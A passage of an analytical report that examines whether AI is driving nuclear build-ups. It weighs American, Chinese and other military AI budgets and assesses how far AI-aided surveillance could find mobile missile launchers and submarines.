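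Golden Dome, the missile shield that Trump announced in January 2025, is the sort of system Putin was complaining about. The Pentagon wants it to stop "large missile barrages and other advanced aerial attacks", according to the defence strategy described in Fox News' *Pentagon warns future wars may hit US soil*. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, has said that his staff are choosing places to defend against nuclear-armed adversaries, according to Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. The stated reason is Russian and Chinese missiles, some of which Russia says it built to get past American defences. This looks like a real cycle of response, and it began long before modern AI. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons, but failed because Reagan would not limit his missile-defence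 programme.

Golden Dome is still mostly a plan. SIPRI cites an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. The Pentagon has asked for $17.5 billion for the current fiscal year, most of it in a bill that Congress may not pass. Twelve companies have passed a first ground test for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due in 2027 and 2028.

France made the most recent of these decisions. On 2 March 2026 Macron announced the country's first increase in warheads since 1992, together with a doctrine of "forward deterrence" that involves other European states. AFP's *France to increase nuclear warheads, work with allies to protect Europe* (2026) quotes him on the need to face "multiple threats" and gives Russia's war in Ukraine and doubts about the American commitment to Europe as background to the speech. *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the same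 background. None of these reasons concerns AI, although chatbots had made the technology famous more than three years earlier. The British government came a little closer to citing AI in 2021, when it raised its warhead ceiling partly because of "technological and doctrinal threats", but it didn't say which technologies it meant.

### AI as cause, accelerator or justification

The dates mostly contradict the claim that AI started the build-up. The American replacement programme, Russia's new weapons, Britain's higher warhead ceiling and China's silos all came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Golden Dome and the French increase came later, but officials gave reasons other than AI for both.

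The dates are less decisive for China. Image recognition had been improving for years by 2021, and planners prepare for what they expect a rival to have in ten or twenty years. So the timing rules out today's language models as a reason for the silos, but not fear of AI-aided surveillance.

That fear is the strongest argument that AI has played a role officials don't state. China has long relied on hiding missiles on trucks. If its planners came to believe that satellites and image-recognition software would one day find the trucks, they had good reason to add a force that relies on numbers instead. An attacker who aims two warheads at each silo would need 200 for every hundred silos, about 15 per cent of the warheads the United States has on ballistic missiles. Kristensen and Korda think that the missiles in the new fields carry one warhead each, although China has had the technology to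 fit several since the 1980s. One would expect single warheads if the silos were meant to absorb an attack rather than to deliver the largest possible one. A government with this fear would have little reason to publicise it, since it would be admitting that its mobile missiles were vulnerable.

But all of this can also be explained without AI. More accurate American missiles, better satellites and missile defence would each give China a reason to want more launchers, and the 2019 white paper already contained complaints about space and missile defence. China has also kept its mobile missiles and, by the Pentagon's assessment, is building more missile submarines, which would be odd if its leaders had given up on hiding its nuclear forces. The AI explanation may be true, at least in part, but nothing in the public record favours it over the others.

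AI could also affect warhead numbers indirectly, through missile defence. Suppose a state wants 20 warheads to reach their targets after it has suffered a first strike. If the enemy's defences stop half the warheads it launches, it needs 40 to survive the strike. If better software raises the interception rate to three-quarters, it needs 80. Golden Dome would have to track many missiles at once and assign interceptors to them within minutes, and machine learning might well help with that. So a rival that builds more warheads because of Golden Dome could be responding partly to AI without mentioning it. This is still a forecast, because the interceptors have yet to fly. Russia and China also objected to American missile defences long before such software existed.

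There is even less evidence that AI is speeding up the build-up. No government is publicly known to have enlarged a programme or brought it forward after learning of a rival's AI. The large American, Russian and British programmes are running late. Kristensen and Korda list the usual drivers of modernisation as ageing weapons, the wish for new capabilities, media hype and lobbying, the lack of treaties and, perhaps most important, the need to keep a second-strike force safe from an adversary's improvements. AI could fall under the last of these, but they don't name it. They discuss it separately, as a growing uncertainty in nuclear command systems, where they assume it is mostly used for support work such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

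It is easier to show that people cite AI, or technology in general, when they argue about nuclear forces. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) calls for Washington to update its nuclear posture, and cites "threats from emerging technologies" alongside two nuclear-armed adversaries and the poor prospects for arms control. Its outside experts don't speak for the government, and Kadlec's argument rests on China and Russia. China's government does cite AI in an official document, as a danger to strategic stability. But the same document denies any build-up beyond the minimum, so Beijing can hardly use AI there to justify an expansion it doesn't admit to.

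## What the major powers spend on military AI

Nobody knows how much the major powers spend on military AI. The United States publishes more than any other country, but even its total varies several-fold depending on what is included. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that link its sensors, commanders and weapons. According to the Pentagon's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), $46.0 billion of this would pay for computing infrastructure and would come from a special bill that Congress may not pass. Without that item, the request is $12.5 billion, about 1.1 per cent of the regular defence budget.

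### What a budget figure can mean

The Pentagon can spend the money in a budget request only after Congress appropriates it. The Pentagon then commits the money by signing contracts, and contractors may wait years for payment. News headlines usually give the requested amount because the request comes first.

The 2027 request is harder to interpret than most because it has two parts. About $1.1 trillion is regular funding, which Congress votes on every year. The other $350 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass a one-time package. Even when such a package passes, the Pentagon is slow to commit the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half the money from the previous package almost a year after Congress passed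 it.

What counts as AI matters even more. Most of a drone's price covers its airframe, engine, sensors and weapons, and people fly many drones by remote control. In its 2026 budget request, the Pentagon listed $13.4 billion under "autonomy". Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* divides this into $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems. These add up to about $12 billion, or 90 per cent of the total, leaving about $1.4 billion for everything else, including software that isn't part of a particular vehicle.

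The money was also spread across 348 budget lines. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, describes an analysis that traced it by searching budget documents for the words "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". Such a search picks up drones that contain almost no AI and misses intelligence programs described in other words.

Counting private investment in data centres and AI companies as military spending would inflate the total much further. According to Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, investors have invested heavily in American defence technology companies, but these companies receive less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's contract dollars. Lackey's firm sells AI planning software to the military and wants Congress to spend more on it.

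Official totals can also be too low. Lackey explains that military commands buy most of their AI software from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. An analyst who looks only at research and weapons purchases will miss that spending.

### The American requests for 2025, 2026 and 2027

The Pentagon changed its categories each year, so its published figures don't form a series.

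| Fiscal year | Amount requested | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI, without most drones |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated vehicles, with some software |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion | AI, computing infrastructure and command networks |
| 2027 | $54.0 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |

The 2026 request was the first to give autonomy its own section, according to a defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. The sevenfold rise from the 2025 figure for AI to the 2026 figure for autonomy is mostly due to the two figures covering different things.

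The two autonomy figures are easier to compare. They increase fourfold, from $13.4 billion in 2026 to $54.0 billion in 2027, but $39.2 billion of the 2027 figure depends on reconciliation. The remaining $14.8 billion is only about 10 per cent more than the 2026 figure, before adjusting for inflation.

The Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, up from $225.9 million in 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) put the rise at more than 24,000 per cent, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) said it might be the largest one-year increase for any defence office. Part of the increase reflects reorganisation. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance. The 2027 figure therefore covers work that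 many offices used to do, whereas the 2026 figure was the budget of one small office.

The $75 billion in Bloomberg Government's title is a reasonable total for drones and defences against them. The Overview Book lists $54.0 billion for autonomous systems and $20.6 billion for defences against drones, which makes $74.6 billion. The total is easy to get wrong because the Overview Book also gives $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance, which already includes $14.4 billion of the counter-drone money. Adding the full $20.6 billion to Drone Dominance would count that $14.4 billion twice. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), a set of slides, adds to the confusion by using the same figure of $20.6 billion for "other" autonomous systems outside Drone Dominance.

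### What Congress did with the 2027 request

The House Appropriations Committee approved its defence bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill gives the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group $1 billion and the main counter-drone task force $1.4 billion (Breaking Defense, 2026). The group's $1 billion equals the difference between the $54.6 billion requested for it and the $53.6 billion that depends on reconciliation, so the committee probably funded only the regular part of the request. The $1 billion would still be more than four times the group's 2026 budget.

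Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Concerned With 'Risky' Reconciliation Approach To Fund Munitions, F-35 Plans* quotes the same committee's complaint that reconciliation is an "uncertain" way to pay for important weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee agreed. It kept its total almost the same as the regular request, but recommended about $92 billion more than the Pentagon asked for in areas including drones, missile defence, shipbuilding and munitions. It argued that one-time funding would not achieve lasting progress in any of them. Its summary doesn't specify how much of the $92 billion is for drones, or whether any of it is for AI.

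By August, three of the four congressional committees that handle the defence budget had marked up the request, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026). Committee votes do not appropriate money, and the reconciliation package was in doubt. Lackey wrote in July that senior Republican appropriators had discouraged the idea. The White House's $87.6 billion emergency request, sent to Congress in June, had no dedicated money for AI software either. It included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no details of what that would buy.

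Under the House bill, AI is also meant to save money. House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who opposed the bill, object that it would let Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut $1 billion across the department on the assumption that AI tools will make up for the cuts.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two weeks later he told an Army conference that the Pentagon wanted roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding for autonomous and robotic systems, which he described as a one-time investment that would take the stockpile from thousands of weapons to millions. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treats this figure as separate from the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, but notes that the budget documents don't make clear whether it is the same money,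 or whether all of it would buy drones. Both sums depend on reconciliation and are close in size, so Hegseth may have been rounding. Adding them to get a request of more than $100 billion could therefore count the same money twice.

### Reducing a headline figure to its AI share

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides all $53.6 billion of Drone Dominance funding into five items, four of which are mainly for things other than AI.

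| Item | Removed ($ billion) | Left ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance request | – | 53.6 |
| Defences against other people's drones | 14.4 | 39.2 |
| Logistics, including leased sites and containers | 13.5 | 25.7 |
| Personnel, training and exercises | 4.3 | 21.4 |
| Purchases of drones and other unmanned vehicles | 16.9 | 4.5 |

The last $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent of the headline figure, is for "collaborative autonomy", the software, controls and interfaces that would let many machines work together. Some of this money would pay for ordinary engineering and tests, so the $4.5 billion may overstate the spending on AI.

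But the items in the table also contain some AI. A drone may carry software that recognises targets, and a counter-drone system may use it to tell a drone from a bird. The Pentagon doesn't publish how much of the cost of these items goes to AI. If AI accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost of the vehicles and the counter-drone systems, it adds between $3.1 billion and $6.3 billion, which brings the AI share of the whole initiative to roughly $8 billion to $11 billion, or 14 to 20 per cent. That assumption could easily be wrong, especially for cheap drones that a person steers.

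A fair estimate of AI's share of the $53.6 billion headline figure is therefore $4.5 billion to $11 billion, and the Pentagon has only requested this money. It also calls Drone Dominance a multi-year investment, so it would not spend the full amount in 2027. If it spread the money evenly over three years, the AI share would be $1.5 billion to $3.7 billion a year.

None of the five items has a stated nuclear mission, so outsiders cannot identify any of the money as nuclear spending. The true nuclear share might be higher. The counter-drone money would protect more than 250 sites, which could include bomber or missile bases, and the vehicle purchases include underwater craft that might one day help find submarines. The Pentagon keeps further details classified, but the public evidence does not support calling Drone Dominance nuclear spending.

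In the same document, the Pentagon also requests $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", but the name alone doesn't show whether the money has a nuclear purpose. The Pentagon says only that it will "accelerate disruptive capabilities", and "deterrence" in its budgets often has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The Pacific Deterrence Initiative, for example, pays for exercises, bases and missile defences in Asia.

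Another way to look for AI spending is to start from the nuclear budget. The Pentagon asked for $71.4 billion for nuclear forces in 2027, compared with about $60 billion in the 2026 request in the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025). The Overview Book lists five programmes for command aircraft, communications satellites and missile-warning satellites. Together they cost $7.5 billion in 2025 and $7.8 billion in 2026. The 2027 request is $12.3 billion, 58 per cent more than in 2026, but most of the five programmes replace older aircraft and satellites. More than half of the increase is for satellites in lower orbits that would track advanced missiles and hypersonic gliders, and the stated reason is the threat from new foreign missiles, not a rival's AI.

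The Overview Book gives no AI share for any of the five. AI spending would be $123 million if it made up 1 per cent of their combined cost, and $1.2 billion if it made up 10 per cent. The public budget provides no basis for choosing between these figures.

### China, Russia and the other nuclear powers

China's government publishes an annual defence budget but no figure for AI. Researchers therefore use the notices that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies post when they buy equipment. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 AI-related contracts among the records for April to November 2020. They estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment, about the same order of magnitude as the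 Pentagon's unclassified AI budget at the time.

An earlier CSET study, by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold in 2019, estimated that China spent between $0.3 billion and $2.7 billion on military AI research in 2018. The upper figure is nine times the lower one because so little of the budget is public. This research estimate shouldn't be added to the later one for equipment, because they cover different years and some projects could fall under both.

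In 2025 Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, also at CSET, examined 2,857 AI-related Chinese defence contract notices from 2023 and 2024, or about 119 a month, compared with 43 a month in the 2020 study. The two studies used different searches and records, so these figures don't show that Chinese purchases nearly tripled, and a count of contracts doesn't measure their value. Public notices also leave out secret contracts, which probably include the most sensitive nuclear work.

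A current figure for China therefore depends on an assumed growth rate. If the 2020 estimate was right and AI spending has since risen by about 7 per cent a year, in line with the official defence budget, spending would be $2.4 billion in 2026. At 25 per cent a year, it would be $6.1 billion. Actual spending could fall outside this range, because the 2020 figure was a minimum and the growth rates are only illustrations.

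Exchange rates add another uncertainty. If a team of programmers costs half as much in China as in the United States, $1 billion spent on salaries in China buys as much work as $2 billion in the United States. The same adjustment would be wrong for advanced chips, which China buys at world prices or, because of American export controls, at higher ones. An estimate that converts the whole budget at one rate will therefore be wrong for either salaries or chips.

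The other nuclear powers publish even less that is comparable.

| Country | Best public figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| France | About €2 billion for military AI from 2024 to 2030, or some €300 million a year | A plan, which later budgets can change |
| United Kingdom | More than £4 billion for autonomous systems over the current parliament, and more than £1 billion for a network linking sensors and weapons | Mostly covers vehicles and networks, with no separate AI total |
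| India | About 1 billion rupees a year, or some $12 million, for the defence ministry's AI agency | Leaves out AI in drones, radars and other equipment |
| Russia | None | The government classifies much of its detailed military spending |

Only a rough range is possible for Russia's spending on military AI. SIPRI estimated the country's total military spending at $149 billion in 2024. If between 0.1 and 1 per cent of that went to AI, the sum would be about $150 million to $1.5 billion, but those percentages are guesses. Russia has spent heavily on drones for its war in Ukraine, and counting them all as AI would give a much larger but less meaningful figure.

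Together, these figures suggest that the United States spends more on military AI than any other country, and probably several times more than China. That conclusion is fairly safe for publicly identifiable spending. The figures are weaker evidence of a similar lead in capability, because a Chinese unit may pay less for the same work and may use commercial models whose development it didn't fund.

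### Is the growth unusual, and what is causing it?

The American request for military spending as a whole easily passes the pace test. It would raise the Pentagon's total by 44 per cent, from $1.01 trillion to $1.45 trillion. Wallace's threshold for an arms race was 10 per cent a year after inflation. But Congress may reject the reconciliation package. If it approves only the rest, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, an increase of 9 per cent before inflation, which is below the threshold.

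AI spending is growing faster than the total budget. Excluding computing infrastructure, the 2027 request for AI and command networks is $12.5 billion. If this sum also includes the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence and $500 million for a set of AI demonstration projects, both of which depend on reconciliation, the regular request is $9.6 billion. In 2025 the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI. Part of the increase comes from counting command networks and other items that the earlier figure left out. Even if that accounts for half of the increase, the request has more than tripled in two years. At $9.6 billion to $12.5 billion, AI would still take up only 0.9 to 1.1 per cent of the regular 2027 request, close to Scharre's estimate of roughly 1 per cent.

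Nobody can properly apply the pace test to China, because there is no annual series for its military AI spending. This also limits the response test, since showing that American spending follows Chinese spending, or the reverse, requires knowing when each rose. The public record has several years of American budget requests in changing categories and a few one-off estimates of Chinese spending made by different methods.

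The evidence that rivalry with China drives this spending is mixed. The Overview Book says that the new computing infrastructure is meant "to win the AI arms race", and it names China as the country to deter in the Pacific. Replicator, a programme that the Pentagon announced in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones, was also meant to counter China, according to Defense One (2026). By 2025 it was struggling without steady funding, and the Pentagon folded it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Fear of China may have been the main motive, but it did not produce much money for the programme in its first two years.

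The war in Ukraine explains the drone spending at least as well as rivalry between the powers does. When DefenseScoop asked about the 2027 request, a Pentagon official named Whitney pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight "drone-on-drone" at low cost and in large numbers. The Mandatory Budget Overview also cites lessons from recent conflicts as the reason to buy small drones in bulk. Russia, Britain and other countries can watch the same war and reach the same conclusion, so their budgets may rise together even if none of them is reacting to another's purchases.

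The American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a weaker explanation for the overall increase, because President Trump had already called for a $1.5 trillion military budget on 7 January. The war did make munitions and drone defences look more urgent. It also drained the accounts that commands use to buy AI software, which may have slowed AI adoption.

The Pentagon's planned purchases give some further evidence of what is driving its spending. The cheap attack drones suggest the influence of the war in Ukraine, which made such weapons famous. The plan also includes a $13.5 billion supply network of leased sites and thousands of containers that could work without military transport. It would be more useful across the long distances of the Pacific, which suggests that China also shaped the plan. The $46 billion for computing has a third likely cause, since private companies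 have developed much more capable models and the Pentagon needs computers to run them. China's armed forces could buy more computing for the same reason, even if the Pentagon bought none.

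## Surveillance: can AI find hidden missiles and submarines?

Military AI could most directly endanger a state's nuclear weapons by helping another state find the mobile missiles and submarines kept for retaliation. We cannot tell from budgets whether AI puts any state's nuclear weapons in danger.

Hiding missiles has worked well in the past. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, as Lieber and Press note in their Belfer Center brief. Since the 1990s, mobile missiles have become the preferred nuclear weapon of almost every nuclear state except the United States, according to *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken 2020). Precise weapons had made fixed sites too easy to hit.

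### Following a launcher from sensor to strike

Suppose a truck carrying a nuclear missile leaves its garrison in a crisis. To destroy it, an attacker must have a sensor covering the area, notice the truck, recognise it as a launcher, track it and hit it before it has gone far. AI can help with most of these steps, but much more with the early ones than with the strike itself.

Satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which they have over land about 30 per cent of the time. Software cannot find a launcher in a photograph if cloud blocked the camera's view of it. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, checked a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. A satellite camera could have photographed all four at once in less than 1 per cent of those hours.

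Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes it collects along a satellite's path into a detailed picture of the ground, and moving-target radar detects vehicles because their motion shifts the echo's frequency. An attacker needs both, because moving-target radar loses a launcher when it parks. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for finding mobile launchers. The system would have cost $66 billion to $95 billion over 20 years and produced images of a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

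Radar satellites are now much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that these small radars can search only about a hundredth as much ground as the large ones in the 2007 study. Matching one large satellite would therefore take about a hundred small ones, at $500 million to $1 billion, so the price of searching a given area has fallen much less than the price of a satellite. The main advantage of having many satellites is that they pass overhead more often. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could keep the Earth's surface under persistent watch.

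AI helps most by scanning all of these images, which are too many for people to look through, and marking the few that deserve a person's attention. It can also combine satellite images with other clues. Bracken expects the breakthrough to come from using many sensors together, including drone video, security cameras, hacked computers and mobile phones, with AI to "aim" the whole system. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews with 32 experts, gives the example of a smartphone, which can exchange as many as 200 fields of data with a cell tower. Data brokers may later sell some of that data, so a crew member's phone might reveal a launcher that no satellite had found.

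Launchers are hard to identify reliably because trucks far outnumber them. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 trucks, and a program flags 99 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of the trucks. It finds 99 launchers but also raises 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven is real.

A second sensor with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 10 and still confirm 98 launchers, if its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's. But if both sensors mistook the same long tanker trucks for launchers, the second would repeat all 1,000 false alarms. The attacker could also reduce false alarms by searching less ground. If the launchers had to stay on a few roads that carried only 1,000 trucks, the first sensor alone would raise about 10 false alarms.

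Fetter and Sankaran give a more pessimistic example, in which a program that misidentifies only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles still produces about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies a million other vehicles for each launcher, compared with a thousand in the calculation above, and the number of false targets depends as much on the amount of traffic as on the software's error rate.

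A program's own estimate of its accuracy can be badly wrong too. The US Air Force trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then tested it on several missiles viewed from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its own estimate was 90 per cent. That was in 2021 or earlier, and image recognition has improved since. But an army may never rehearse with all its disguises in peacetime, and then even a much better program would have no examples of what the launchers will look like in a war.

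Once the attacker has identified a launcher, it has to keep track of it. In 2024 the American company Planet had 21 high-resolution camera satellites that passed over a given place about six times a day. At 50 km/h a launcher could drive 200 kilometres between passes. Planet's plan for up to 30 passes a day would cut that distance to as little as 40 kilometres. AI can narrow the search by matching a vehicle in one image with the same vehicle in the next, or by predicting its route and directing other sensors along it.

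The weapon then has to arrive before the launcher moves too far. A launcher moving at 50 km/h can be anywhere within 25 kilometres of its last known position after 30 minutes, a circle of about 1,960 square kilometres. After five minutes the circle covers about 55 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the time. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, so the larger circle is more realistic.

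AI can shorten only part of this delay. If analysts take 30 minutes to confirm a sighting and the missile takes another 30 to arrive, the circle grows to about 7,850 square kilometres. Software that confirmed the sighting in one minute would reduce the area to about 2,100 square kilometres. Almost all of the remaining delay would be flight time.

An attacker needs far fewer warheads if mobile launchers have to stay on roads. Suppose a launcher travels at 50 km/h and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. After half an hour, a launcher confined to one road could be anywhere along a 50-kilometre stretch, which nine warheads would cover. If it could drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle with a 25-kilometre radius, which would take at least 70. Destroying 100 launchers would therefore take 900 warheads in the first case, about two-thirds of the number the United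 States now has on its ballistic missiles, and at least 7,000 in the second, nearly twice its entire usable stockpile. Heavy trucks can't cross open country at 50 km/h, so the true requirement is probably somewhere in between. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each launcher would take up to a dozen warheads if it is on a single road, and at least several dozen if it can use several roads or leave them.

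An attacker could instead fire from closer. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that a submarine's missile on a low, fast path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes, which would shrink the circle to about 220 square kilometres. Sending new coordinates to a missile in flight would also help. The United States has not built its nuclear missiles to receive them, for fear that an enemy could interfere with the signal or divert the warhead.

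### Why destroying most of the launchers is not enough

An attack that destroyed 95 of 100 launchers would still leave five nuclear missiles to fire back. If each launcher has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

| Assumption | Chance that no launcher survives |
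|---|---|
| 100 launchers, each destroyed with 95 per cent probability, independently | 0.6 per cent |
| The same, with 99 per cent probability | 37 per cent |
| The same as the first row, with 200 launchers | 0.004 per cent |
| 100 launchers in ten garrisons, with a 95 per cent chance of destroying everything in each | 60 per cent |
| 100 launchers that all survive or all die together, with a 95 per cent chance of destruction | 95 per cent |

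Each launcher is in as much danger in the last row as in the first, but now all 100 survive or are destroyed together. One failure, such as the attacker's software not recognising a new disguise, would save them all, while one success, such as hacking a network that reveals every position, would lead to the loss of them all. An attacker who wrongly assumed that failures were independent would expect about five launchers to survive, when all 100 might.

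The garrison row shows why the start of a crisis is so dangerous. Russia and China can disperse their launchers when they go on high alert, and an attacker who struck before they dispersed would avoid most of the search described above. Even surveillance that revealed only preparations to disperse could therefore create pressure to attack early, as Fetter and Sankaran warn. Bracken says that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so could provoke an attack.

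Missile defences would improve the attacker's odds. If each surviving launcher fired one warhead and the defences stopped half of them, the chance that no warhead got through would rise from 0.6 to 8 per cent in the independent case. If the defences stopped three-quarters, the chance would be 28 per cent.

A state that fears losing launchers independently of one another can add more of them. But another hundred identical trucks would do little good against a hacked network, because they would use the same network. A state that fears such a hack would do better to add another kind of weapon, such as silos or submarines.

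### Submarines and the limits of physics

Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so navies mainly listen for submarines. AI can help pick out the faint, regular sounds of machinery from the noise of waves and shipping. But it can only work with sound that reaches the sensor, and the quietest submarines make very little.

Much of the speculation about satellites concerns submarine wakes. Pimpale argues that a large constellation of radar satellites could find submarines by detecting these surface disturbances. Fetter and Sankaran accept that radar in its most detailed mode might detect the waves of 10 to 20 centimetres that a shallow, fast submarine raises. But the operator would have to know where to point the radar, because one that scans wide areas has roughly a tenth of the resolution. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would leave no detectable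 surface waves, and missile submarines have good reason to travel slowly and deep.

Pimpale also proposes satellites with lasers that could find even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres in clear weather. This would be a more serious threat, but he presents it as a future possibility that AI could make affordable by the mid-2030s.

Submarines can also be detected magnetically, because a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times more sensitive to reach ten times as far. A conventional sensor can detect a well-protected missile submarine from a few hundred metres away. A superconducting sensor that is 1,000 times more sensitive might detect one from a few kilometres away, and Fetter and Sankaran put the theoretical limit at perhaps 10 kilometres. Natural variations in the Earth's field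 are many orders of magnitude larger than the submarine's signal. AI might help remove some of this noise, but nobody has shown that it could remove enough for reliable use at sea.

Even perfect sensors would have to cover a vast area of ocean to find missile submarines. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres while staying within missile range of Russia. A sensor with a range of 5 kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so continuous coverage would take nearly 4 million of them. An aircraft carrying one of these sensors at 120 km/h could sweep about 28,800 square kilometres a day, so searching the whole area daily would take more than 10,000 aircraft in the air at all times. A day after being found, a submarine moving at only 5 knots could be 220 kilometres away.

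These figures are for the country with the largest patrol area. If a state kept its submarines within a million square kilometres near its own coast, about 35 such aircraft could sweep the area daily, provided none were shot down. An enemy could also place sensors in narrow passages, such as the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines, and try to follow each submarine that came through. Submarines were vulnerable long before modern AI, as the American navy showed by trailing Soviet submarines during the Cold War.

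Following a very quiet submarine for weeks is a separate problem. Fetter and Sankaran think only a nuclear-powered underwater drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. The submarine could also release hundreds of cheap magnetic decoys, some with much stronger fields than its own. AI seems most likely to help by combining weak clues, such as a departure from port, a noise in a strait and a pattern from earlier patrols. That might tell a navy where to search, but it would fall far short of enabling the navy to destroy every submarine within minutes.

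### Will the hiders keep up?

Lieber and Press think that nuclear forces are becoming easier to find and harder to hide. They point to better radar satellites and drones, sensors on the ground, and computers that process the data much faster than in 1991. Their 2017 brief still describes finding mobile forces as a major challenge. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, was similarly cautious in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), writing that new sensors and data analysis "may" expose mobile missiles and submarines.

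Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, goes further in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026). He claims that AI combined with other technologies already makes it possible to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. To explain how, he describes the phone apps that American drivers can use in return for a discount on their car insurance. An insurer can use the phone's location data to work out how fast a customer accelerates, or whether a teenager has borrowed the car. The example illustrates well how much software can infer from ordinary data, but these drivers have agreed to carry the sensor, whereas a missile crew would be trying to avoid one. Bracken also puts aircraft carriers in the same category as missiles, although a carrier is far easier to recognise than a launcher among thousands of trucks.

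Edward Geist takes the opposite view in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains Geist's two reasons for doubting that more data will expose everything. First, some of the data will be false, because sensors fail and enemies lie, and deciding which data to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply. Second, the computation needed to fit all the reports into one consistent picture can grow faster than any computer's capacity to do it.

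The argument from computing is the weaker of the two. Lin points out that it applies to the worst possible case, and that an attacker might get by with an approximate answer or meet only easier cases. But the hiding state can make the calculation harder by scattering decoys and false radio signals.

Lin finds Geist's point about adaptation especially important, since many studies assume that the hider will do nothing while the seeker improves. The hider knows its own equipment and can test disguises against simulated attacks, whereas the seeker has to guess. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like a common type of lorry, with hundreds of thousands on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a state could now use AI to generate convincing false radio traffic and place hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. Geist calls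 such combinations of deception "fog-of-war machines", and Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, lists radar deception and AI-made fakes among their parts.

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program misclassify it. The same altered image often fools other programs too, so a country hiding missiles doesn't need a copy of the enemy's software. In 2020, one group of researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against this kind of attack. But most such experiments use digital images, and it would be much harder to paint a truck with a pattern that works from every angle, in all weathers and on radar.

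That difficulty is the best reason to take Bracken's argument seriously. A decoy has to fool every sensor at once. An inflatable launcher might look right on camera but would have the wrong radar echo, no convoy and no crew with phones. Each extra type of sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive, though hiding the real launcher among ordinary trucks avoids some of that cost.

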